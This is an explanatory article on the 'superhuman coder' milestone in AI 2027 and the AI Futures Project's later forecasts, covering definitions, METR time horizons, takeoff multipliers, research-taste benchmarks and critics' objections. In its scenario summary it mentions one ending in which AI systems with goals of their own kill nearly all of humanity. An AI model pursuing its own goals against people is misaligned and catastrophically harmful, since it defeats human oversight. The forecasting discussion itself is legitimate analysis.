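# The superhuman coder milestone in AI forecasts: its definition, its predicted dates and their revisions

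## What is a superhuman coder, and where does the idea come from?

A superhuman coder (SC) is a hypothetical AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and at much lower cost. Forecasters use it as a milestone for the point at which an AI company could use AI for all its programming. They care about it mainly because it might speed up AI research. Researchers test new ideas by writing and running code, so a company with a superhuman coder could carry out its experiments with far less human labour, and might then build better AI sooner.

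The milestone became widely known in April 2025, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, an imagined history of the years up to 2030 in which the arrival of a superhuman coder is the turning point. The same group has since revised its dates several times, moving them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Its forecasters disagree by years, and in December 2025 they replaced the milestone with a somewhat weaker one. A statement such as "they now expect it in 2029" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which forecaster and which milestone it refers to.

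### The scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, wrote the first draft early that year. Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy, joined some months later, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, made the forecasts of security and compute (the processing power that AI companies use to train and run their models). The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

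The text is a chronicle in the present tense. It starts in mid-2025 and at first covers several months at a time, then slows to single months in 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American developer leads the field, with its rivals three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In one of the two published endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly all of humanity in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and keeps its AI under control. Technical supplements cover compute, timelines, the speed of progress after automation, the goals of AI systems, and security.

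In the story, an AI called Agent-1 is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. In January 2027, its successor, Agent-2, is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments. Two breakthroughs in how the models reason and learn then lead to Agent-3, the superhuman coder, in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it on about 6% of its compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues equate this workforce to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, because several copies of the model work together to do the job of each coder. Algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of four, much less than the size of the workforce might suggest. The human engineers stay on staff because Agent-3 is still weak at research taste, the skill of choosing what to study and which experiments to run. Superintelligence follows about a year after coding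 is automated.

In Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland described the March 2027 date as only loosely connected to the timelines supplement. The authors did the timelines work late in the project, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The supplement mainly explained their reasoning, and the takeoff forecast had some influence on the spacing between milestones. The story and the forecasts are therefore separate pieces of evidence about what the authors believed, and they give slightly different dates.

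### The formal definition

The supplement *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the milestone numerically. A company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing the coding tasks of AI research on average 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents at once, each taking about one working day to do a task that occupies the company's best engineer for 30. Together, the agents would have the nominal output of 180,000 engineers as good as the company's best, or 900 for every engineer it employs. By the same arithmetic, Agent-3's 50,000 coders would satisfy the definition at a company with up to about 1,650 research engineers, leaving aside the extra percentage point of compute.

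The 5% limit leaves most of the company's chips free for training models and running experiments. A system that matched the best engineer but used half of the chips would not count. Because the limit is a share of the compute budget, a company with more chips can meet the definition with a less efficient system.

Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes a task. An agent that writes text a hundred times faster than a person could still fail the test if it spent most of its time on false starts, while needing fewer steps could let an agent pass even if it wrote at an ordinary pace. The agents are compared with the company's best engineer, and they must be able to handle tasks in any of its researchers' areas of expertise.

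The definition covers implementing experiments, but not coming up with the ideas behind them or deciding which to try first. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have research taste at least as good as that of the median researcher at a frontier company, but they did not require it. A company could therefore have a superhuman coder and still depend on people to tell it what to build. The forecast date is when the leading company develops the system internally, which may be some time before anyone outside hears of it.

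### Time horizon

To estimate when AI systems will meet this definition, forecasters need a measure of their progress so far. The one they have used most is the time horizon, developed by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the system succeeds 80% of the time.

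In early 2025 the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, meaning that it completed four out of five tasks that take a skilled person about that long. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model's own working time can differ. Lifland and Jurkovic read METR's data as showing that AI systems were about five times faster than people on average, so the model might have taken about three minutes on such a task. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. At 50% the same model's horizon was longer, because longer tasks are generally harder and a lower required rate allows for more failures.

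A 15-minute horizon is far shorter than the weeks an engineer can spend on one project. One of the two April 2025 models predicted when the superhuman coder would arrive by extrapolating the growth of this horizon, which requires a judgement about how long a horizon would be enough.

### Why a story about 2027 came from people who expected later dates

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years, and it can be summarized in several ways. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The mode is the most likely year. An 80% interval runs from the date by which there is a 10% chance that the event will have happened to the date by which there is a 90% chance.

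The mode and the median can be far apart when the spread is lopsided. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 40% scattered over later decades. The mode is 2027, since no other year has as much as 20%. The median is 2029, because that is when the probabilities first add up to half. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because the event cannot come earlier than today but can be delayed almost without limit.

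In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to some time after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whom the two had asked for an outside view, gave a combined median of 2033. All of these forecasts were final judgements, made after each forecaster had adjusted the models' output for what the models left out. The models on their own gave earlier dates, and 2027 was among the most likely years in each.

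In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period of rapid self-improvement that follows the automation of research, had moved from 2027 to 2028 between the summer of 2024 and the scenario's publication. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and partly, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

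Many readers still took the title as a predicted date. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website explaining that, when they published, 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, and their median estimates were somewhat later. The note is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a broader milestone than SC, though the story has both arriving in the same year.

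The way the team wrote the story probably also made its timeline fast. A writer who asks at each step what is most likely to happen next will rarely include a major delay, because any particular delay is unlikely. But over a long chain of steps some delay is very likely, and it can add more time than a lucky step can save. Lifland told Filan that the team had tried to avoid a story with too few surprises, but probably had not gone far enough.

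### Earlier and parallel milestones

AI 2027 took its form from "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021 that described the next five years of AI one year at a time. More than a year before ChatGPT, the post anticipated models that reason step by step in text, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on the export of AI chips. Its errors, according to Astral Codex Ten, included predicting the export controls for 2024, when they came in 2022, and predicting a wave of AI-generated propaganda that did not appear. The post promised a sequel on 2027 and beyond, but Kokotajlo then went to work for OpenAI, which limited what he could publish, and the sequel was delayed until he left.

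Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, described something closer to the SC milestone in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and that automated research would then greatly speed up progress. His milestone is more demanding than SC because it includes research, which the formal definition of SC leaves out.

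AI companies have also named dates, though for milestones that go beyond coding. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", its term for a still broader milestone, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited Anthropic for making a prediction but put its chance of coming true at around 6%. A company's goal differs from a forecaster's median because a company may set a goal that it expects to miss.

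### The headline dates, April 2025 to November 2026

The later forecasts use three more milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes SC as similar to AC but somewhat stronger. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research, including choosing and interpreting experiments. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work.

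The forecasts also assume different conditions. Those of April 2025 assumed no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption. Those of August 2026 assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, and the forecasters conceded at the time that they had not always been clear about this. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown and presented SAR and TED-AI first.

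For late 2025 and early 2026, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares the new model with the old one. Kokotajlo's AC medians for December and April come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives the December median as its starting point. Lifland's medians are less certain because they come from a news item about that update, AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

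| Published | Milestone | Forecaster | Median (80% interval) | Kind of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | Model output, time horizon | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | Model output, benchmarks and gaps | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | Overall judgement | Lifland and Jurkovic |
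| April 2025 | SC | Jurkovic | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | Overall judgement | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| April 2025 | SC | FutureSearch, three forecasters | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) | Overall judgement | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| May 2025 | SC | Lifland | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | Model output, time horizon | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| May 2025 | SC | Lifland | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | Model output, benchmarks and gaps | Lifland and Jurkovic |
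| December 2025 | Full coding automation | AI Futures Project | About 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | Model output | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Overall judgement | AI Futures Project |
| December 2025 | AC | Lifland | Early 2032 | Overall judgement | AI Productivity |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Overall judgement | AI Futures Project |
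| April 2026 | AC | Lifland | Mid-2030 | Overall judgement | AI Productivity |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | Overall judgement | Lifland and colleagues |
| August 2026 | AC | Halstead | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | Overall judgement | Lifland and colleagues |
| August 2026 | AC | Lifland | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | Overall judgement | Lifland and colleagues |
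| November 2026 | SAR | All authors of the update | Likely during 2027 | Overall judgement | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | All authors of the update | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Overall judgement | Lifland and colleagues |

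## Why was automated coding expected to speed up AI research?

The forecasters cared about the superhuman coder because they expected it to strengthen a feedback loop. Programmers at an AI company write code for experiments, which the company runs on its chips. Researchers use the results to make AI software more efficient, so the company can train a more capable AI with the same compute. That AI then does more and better work on the next round of experiments.

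A company can also improve its AI by buying more chips, but *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the AI 2027 supplement on the period after automation, focuses on software because the feedback loop is faster there. A better algorithm can go into the next training run almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divided AI researchers' work into experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation is writing, running and monitoring experiments. Selection is thinking of experiments, deciding which to run and interpreting the results. A superhuman coder takes over implementation, while the company's best scientists direct large teams of agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master implementation before selection because developers have a great deal of code to train on, and because checking whether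 a program works is easier than checking whether an experiment was worth running.

The forecasters measured AI's contribution by the progress multiplier, the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI assistance that equal one week with it. In the April 2025 timelines models, Jurkovic's median multiplier for a superhuman coder was 5.5, with an 80% interval from 2 to 20, and Lifland's was 8.5, with an interval from 2.5 to 40. The takeoff supplement used 5. These multipliers apply to algorithmic progress, which Lifland and Jurkovic took to be half of AI progress in 2024, with growth in compute as the other half. If compute kept growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 5.5 would make overall AI progress 3.25 times as fast, and 8.5 would make it 4.75 times as fast.

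### Why much faster coding gives a modest speedup

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time, the rest still takes 1 − f of the original time, so the whole job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 50% of the work makes the whole job twice as fast, 80% makes it five times as fast, and 95% makes it 20 times as fast.

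Once coding is fast, speeding it up further hardly helps, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to do next. If coding takes 80% of the time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole job becomes 4.8 times faster, and infinitely fast coding would only raise that to 5. By the same formula, Jurkovic's 5.5 corresponds to removing about 82% of the time research takes, and Lifland's 8.5 to removing about 88%.

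Kokotajlo and Lifland got their figure without this formula, by asking how a company would use its chips differently if coding took almost no time or effort, and guessing the gain from each change. The largest gain came from concentrating chips on the most important project. If the best team normally has 20% of the chips, giving it all of them might make it only 1.5 times faster today, because the chips would sit unused while the team wrote code. A team with a superhuman coder could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and might go five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the benefit to the company's research as a whole at a factor of 1.5 to 3.

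They added a factor of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. They also included a factor of 0.8 to 1 that could lower the total, because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. Together the guesses gave a speedup of 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, which they reduced to 5. Extending the method to SAR gave a speedup of 417, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledged that this was a reason to be wary of the SC figure too.

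Some critics have used Amdahl's law to argue that there is a firm limit on how much AI can speed up research. If gathering data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, they argue, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this would only be true if researchers kept running the same experiments. If implementation took half of researchers' time, and an AI did nothing to speed it up but was far better than people at choosing experiments, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of two. The company using the AI could still progress much faster than that, because it would learn more from each experiment. This reply does not apply to a system that can only code, since it would not choose better experiments.

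### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff supplement has two milestones beyond SAR. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is vastly better at AI research than the best human. The gap between SIAR and SAR is twice the gap between a company's median researcher and its best. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. The table gives the median outputs that Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025, assuming that SC arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing.

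| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 15% chance of no time at all, otherwise 4 years | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The dates come from dividing the human time by a multiplier that rises during each step. Four years of human research would take almost ten months at a constant multiplier of 5 and about two months at 25. With the rising multiplier, the simulation gave about four months. The 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the model also includes outcomes in which the feedback loop stalls.

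The multiplier for SAR rests mainly on surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined human researchers who work 30 times faster with the same number of chips, and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. They guessed from informal polls that this would cut progress per hour of thought to about 22% of normal, for a speedup of roughly 7. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and roughly halved the result to account for the lack of diversity.

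For speedups beyond SAR, the forecasters relied on the answers of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one. Research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. SIAR is above SAR by twice the gap between the median and best researcher, so the forecasters squared 3.25 to get about 10, which raises the speedup from 25 to 250. Eight people is a small sample, and none of them had seen research taste above the human range.

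The model includes diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a company would have accumulated ten years' worth of research by the time it had an AI as good as its median researcher, and would need five more years' worth to match its best. Each jump of that size multiplies the total by 1.5. The step to SIAR is two jumps, so the total must grow from 15 years' worth to about 34, and the difference is the 19 years shown in the table. Each step takes only four or five calendar months because the multiplier rises as the amount of research required rises.

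### Research taste and the condition for acceleration

Better coding cannot keep the loop accelerating for long. Lifland told Filan that even unlimited coding labour would give only about a 15-fold speedup in the newer model, because the company would still have the same chips and the same judgement about what to run on them. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, and Lifland's team defines taste so that a researcher with five times as much gets five times the value from the same experiment compute.

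Whether the loop then speeds up or slows down depends on two quantities. The first, which Lifland calls β, sets how much research each gain requires. To make its software ten times more efficient, a company must multiply its accumulated research by 10 to the power β. The second is m. Software that is ten times more efficient produces an AI whose better taste multiplies the rate of research by 10 to the power m. Successive gains come faster if m is greater than β. If β is 2, for example, each tenfold gain in efficiency requires a hundredfold increase in accumulated research. If m is 3, each gain makes research a thousand times faster, so the next gain takes a tenth as long as the last. If m is 1, research becomes only ten times faster, and the next gain takes ten times as long.

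AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the April models in December, calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's parameters, 38% of its simulations met the condition. The median case did not, and each doubling of the progress multiplier took 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the April 2025 takeoff model each had taken about 30% less time. The test leaves out growth in compute and further gains in coding, so a company could still reach superintelligence without passing it. Lifland's overall estimate in December 2025 was a 30% chance of getting from AC to ASI in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three.

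The least certain input was the speed at which AI systems gain research taste. Nobody had measured it directly, so the AI Futures Project estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range at other skills.

### Measuring research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this skill in October 2026. Its eight open-ended research tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the experiment code so that differences in coding skill don't affect the score. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, within 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding model under the same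 limits. The AI is compared with the best human attempt at each task.

Each model's score, its compute multiplier, is the compute an expert needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the model needs. If the expert takes 20 hours on the chip and the AI takes 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

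The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration. Measured against the experts' results, and ignoring the compute used, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can hold because a model can match an expert's result much sooner without its final result being much better. But to carry research beyond the human level, an AI must also find things that experts would not have found in the time available, and the slower trend is probably the better guide to that ability.

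Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas, and it judged that none contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the tasks may not require them. The models had a clear weakness in checking whether improvements were due to chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

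The tasks are also easier to judge than much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the researcher's choice of problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of 92 comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated rate for human researchers was 77%.

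Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026. The model's probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They presented this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend continues, that it holds at the scale of a leading company's research, and that choosing problems improves as fast as designing experiments. The TASTE result is a reason to doubt the last assumption.

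### Can the loop sustain itself?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that even complete automation of AI research would not set off runaway progress. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress gets harder as it goes on and that companies have had to increase their resources exponentially to keep up the pace, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing down. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September 2026. Two months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which weakens that part of his case, though a faster pace need not be self-sustaining.

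Other estimates put the shortfall much lower. Cunningham and colleagues, in an economic model that Jaffe and Sherburn extended, expressed the loop's strength per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. For progress to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research effort by about 17%. They estimated about 9% from the productivity gains that companies reported, which is too low by a factor of less than two and leaves out improvements in research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their measured trend, the loop sustained itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible.

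This result assumes that AI directs all of the experiments and that no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30%. This second case describes a company that has automated its coding but still pays scientists to direct the work. The stronger result would apply only once the company had reached, or nearly reached, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone.

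*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines another constraint, the time it takes to go round the loop once. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if that time rapidly approaches zero. In Lifland's simplified account of m and β, gains in software efficiency turn directly into better taste, whereas a real company must train a new model before it can benefit from most of them. Even without approaching infinity, growth could still be faster than exponential, which might be fast enough for the events of AI 2027.

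The forecasters had already answered some of these objections. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that compute limits research and that the progress multiplier must eventually level off, but they doubted this would happen soon. Their survey suggested that better researchers could make progress several times faster with the same chips, and companies pay their best researchers very highly. They also thought AI was unlikely to be near the limits of intelligence by the time it could automate research. In December 2025 they moved closer to the view Naam later defended, because in the median case of their new model each doubling took longer than the last. By November 2026, however, METR's findings had led Lifland and colleagues to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. The disagreement is largely about how fast research taste will improve.

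### From AI research to other fields

An AI that surpasses every AI researcher might still be worse than a good surgeon or diplomat at their work. Karthik Tadepalli made this point in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (November 2026), responding to the forecast by Lifland and colleagues that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and that TED-AI might follow the same year. He noted that people who expect slower progress often dispute the step from SAR to TED-AI. They argue that this step requires data from fields outside AI research, which a company may not be able to collect any faster just because it has automated its own laboratory. Tadepalli found the argument plausible but said he had not studied it enough to take a firm position.

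In the takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that skill at AI research would largely carry over to other cognitive tasks. They estimated that extending superintelligence from AI research to all cognitive tasks would take about half as much progress as going from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one (SIAR). They also expected synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, to reduce the need for data from people. But in December 2025, Lifland gave possible data shortages as one reason his own timeline was later than that of the new model, which assumed that data would improve in step with algorithms.

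Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research cannot settle this dispute, because both sides can accept it. If Tadepalli's doubt is justified, SAR could arrive in 2027 with TED-AI still years away, so a forecaster who changes the predicted date of one need not change the other by the same amount.

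## How did the first models of April 2025 date the milestone?

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. In the first, time-horizon extension, they projected the growth of METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder (SC). In the second, benchmarks and gaps, they estimated when AI would match the best humans on a set of research-engineering tasks, then added the time it would need to acquire abilities those tasks don't measure.

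Both models are simulations. A forecaster gave an 80% interval for most inputs. A program then drew a random value for each input, calculated when SC would arrive, and repeated this many times. The forecast is the spread of the resulting dates. Most of the distributions were lognormal, so the median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. For example, an interval from 1 to 100 months has a median of 10 months. Task lengths are in working time, with 40 hours to a week and 2,000 hours to a year.

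### The inputs to time-horizon extension

The model starts from the 15-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80% success. This figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), which compared AI systems with skilled professionals on 170 tasks that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. The researchers ran each system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but both had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

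Lifland and Jurkovic expected faster growth. They put the doubling time since the start of 2024 at about 3.5 months, and at 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks. They weighed these recent trends against the longer record and chose a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent trend because it was based on only seven leading models.

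Deciding how long a horizon SC requires was harder. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* notes that good human programmers can write both short and long programs, so no one length marks the human level. METR had chosen one month for its own extrapolation, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long.

Jurkovic chose a horizon of 1.5 months, or about 250 hours, with an interval from 16 hours to two years. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could already automate much of AI research with a little help from colleagues. He also considered a much lower requirement, because the people METR tested had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's method. That figure is weak support for a low threshold, because Kwa and colleagues considered it artificially low. Their payment scheme encouraged people to give up early on tasks they found difficult.

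Lifland chose a horizon of 10 years on METR's tests, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. He began with a horizon of six months on real work, timed against the best engineers, then raised it because METR's tests differ from real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and their times came from capable people who were new to the code. When METR tried a few real problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a contractor's month of work would take an insider between one and four days. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the difference to shrink on longer tasks, which give a newcomer time to learn the code. Lifland's upper figure of 1,200 years allows for the possibility that METR's tests are a very poor guide to real work, so that an AI would need an enormous horizon on them to handle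 real projects lasting months.

The last major input was the shape of the growth, which could be exponential (every doubling takes the same time), superexponential (each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before) or subexponential (each takes 10% more). Lifland gave these probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

Lifland and Jurkovic had two main arguments for superexponential growth: the apparent acceleration since 2024, and the idea that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. A system that can already plan a month's work, notice its mistakes and correct them may need few new skills to manage two months, whereas going from one day to two could require several. They acknowledged that the second argument might hold for people but not for AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

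Kwa and colleagues also argued that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon, so growth in the horizon would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI arrived. Lifland and Jurkovic were less sure, because METR counts how often an AI succeeds, and even an AI better than any human would have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling as tasks got longer.

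The 10% figure doesn't follow from any of these arguments. Lifland told Filan that he chose it because it seemed roughly reasonable, and the April model included no range of uncertainty for it.

### Counting the doublings

Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 250 hours is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, the ten doublings take 45 months. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all ten take about 29 months.

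Lifland's 10-year horizon is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon, so reaching it takes a little over 16 doublings. The table gives the months required for both medians and for one end of each forecaster's interval, excluding any speedup from AI doing research.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
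| 16 hours (Jurkovic, low end) | 6 | 27 | 21 | 35 |
| 250 hours (Jurkovic, median) | 10 | 45 | 29 | 71 |
| 10 years (Lifland, median) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 | 168 |
| 1,200 years (Lifland, high end) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 | 365 |

If the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's median requirement puts the superhuman coder 28 months later than Jurkovic's does. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the gap is less than eight months, and raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years adds only four more months.

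The reason is that the doubling times form a geometric series. With each doubling taking 0.9 times as long as the one before, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months but never reaches it, and infinitely many doublings fit into that time. (Ten doublings at a constant pace also take 45 months, because the limit of the series is always ten times the first doubling when each is a tenth shorter.)

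The physicist and blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, wrote the rule as an equation for the horizon over time. With the April medians, the horizon after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58. It reaches 250 hours at 29 months and becomes infinite at 45 months, which would be December 2028 if the count starts in March 2025. The time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the rate of shortening, so it doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one.

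A Reddit user tested this by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the real one. According to titotal, the most likely date for SC was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but it implies that the rule holds only over a limited range, and the April model applied it from 15 minutes onwards.

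The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With Lifland's 10-year requirement, a 10% reduction gives 37 months, while 5% gives 51 and 15% gives 28. This 23-month range is wider than the table's range between requirements of 250 hours and 1,200 years. Halving the first doubling time also halves every figure in the table.

### From a long horizon to a superhuman coder

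An AI with the required horizon might still be too slow or too expensive to count as SC. On METR's tasks, AI was already about five times faster than people and perhaps five to ten times cheaper on average. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore added a median of four months, with an interval from two weeks to 30 months. They then subtracted a median of 1.2 months, because METR tests public models and a company may have a better unreleased one.

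The largest adjustment was for AI speeding up research before SC arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic measured the distance to SC in months of progress at the 2024 rate. As AI improves, each calendar month brings more than one month of such progress, so SC arrives sooner. In the code, the multiplier on algorithmic progress rises exponentially from about 1.1 at the start to 5.5 (Jurkovic) or 8.5 (Lifland) at SC. Overall progress speeds up less, because AI does not affect growth in compute in the model. With Lifland's values, the multiplier is about 3.1 halfway to SC, and overall progress is about twice as fast as in 2024. An error in the code made these intermediate speedups larger than the forecasters intended.

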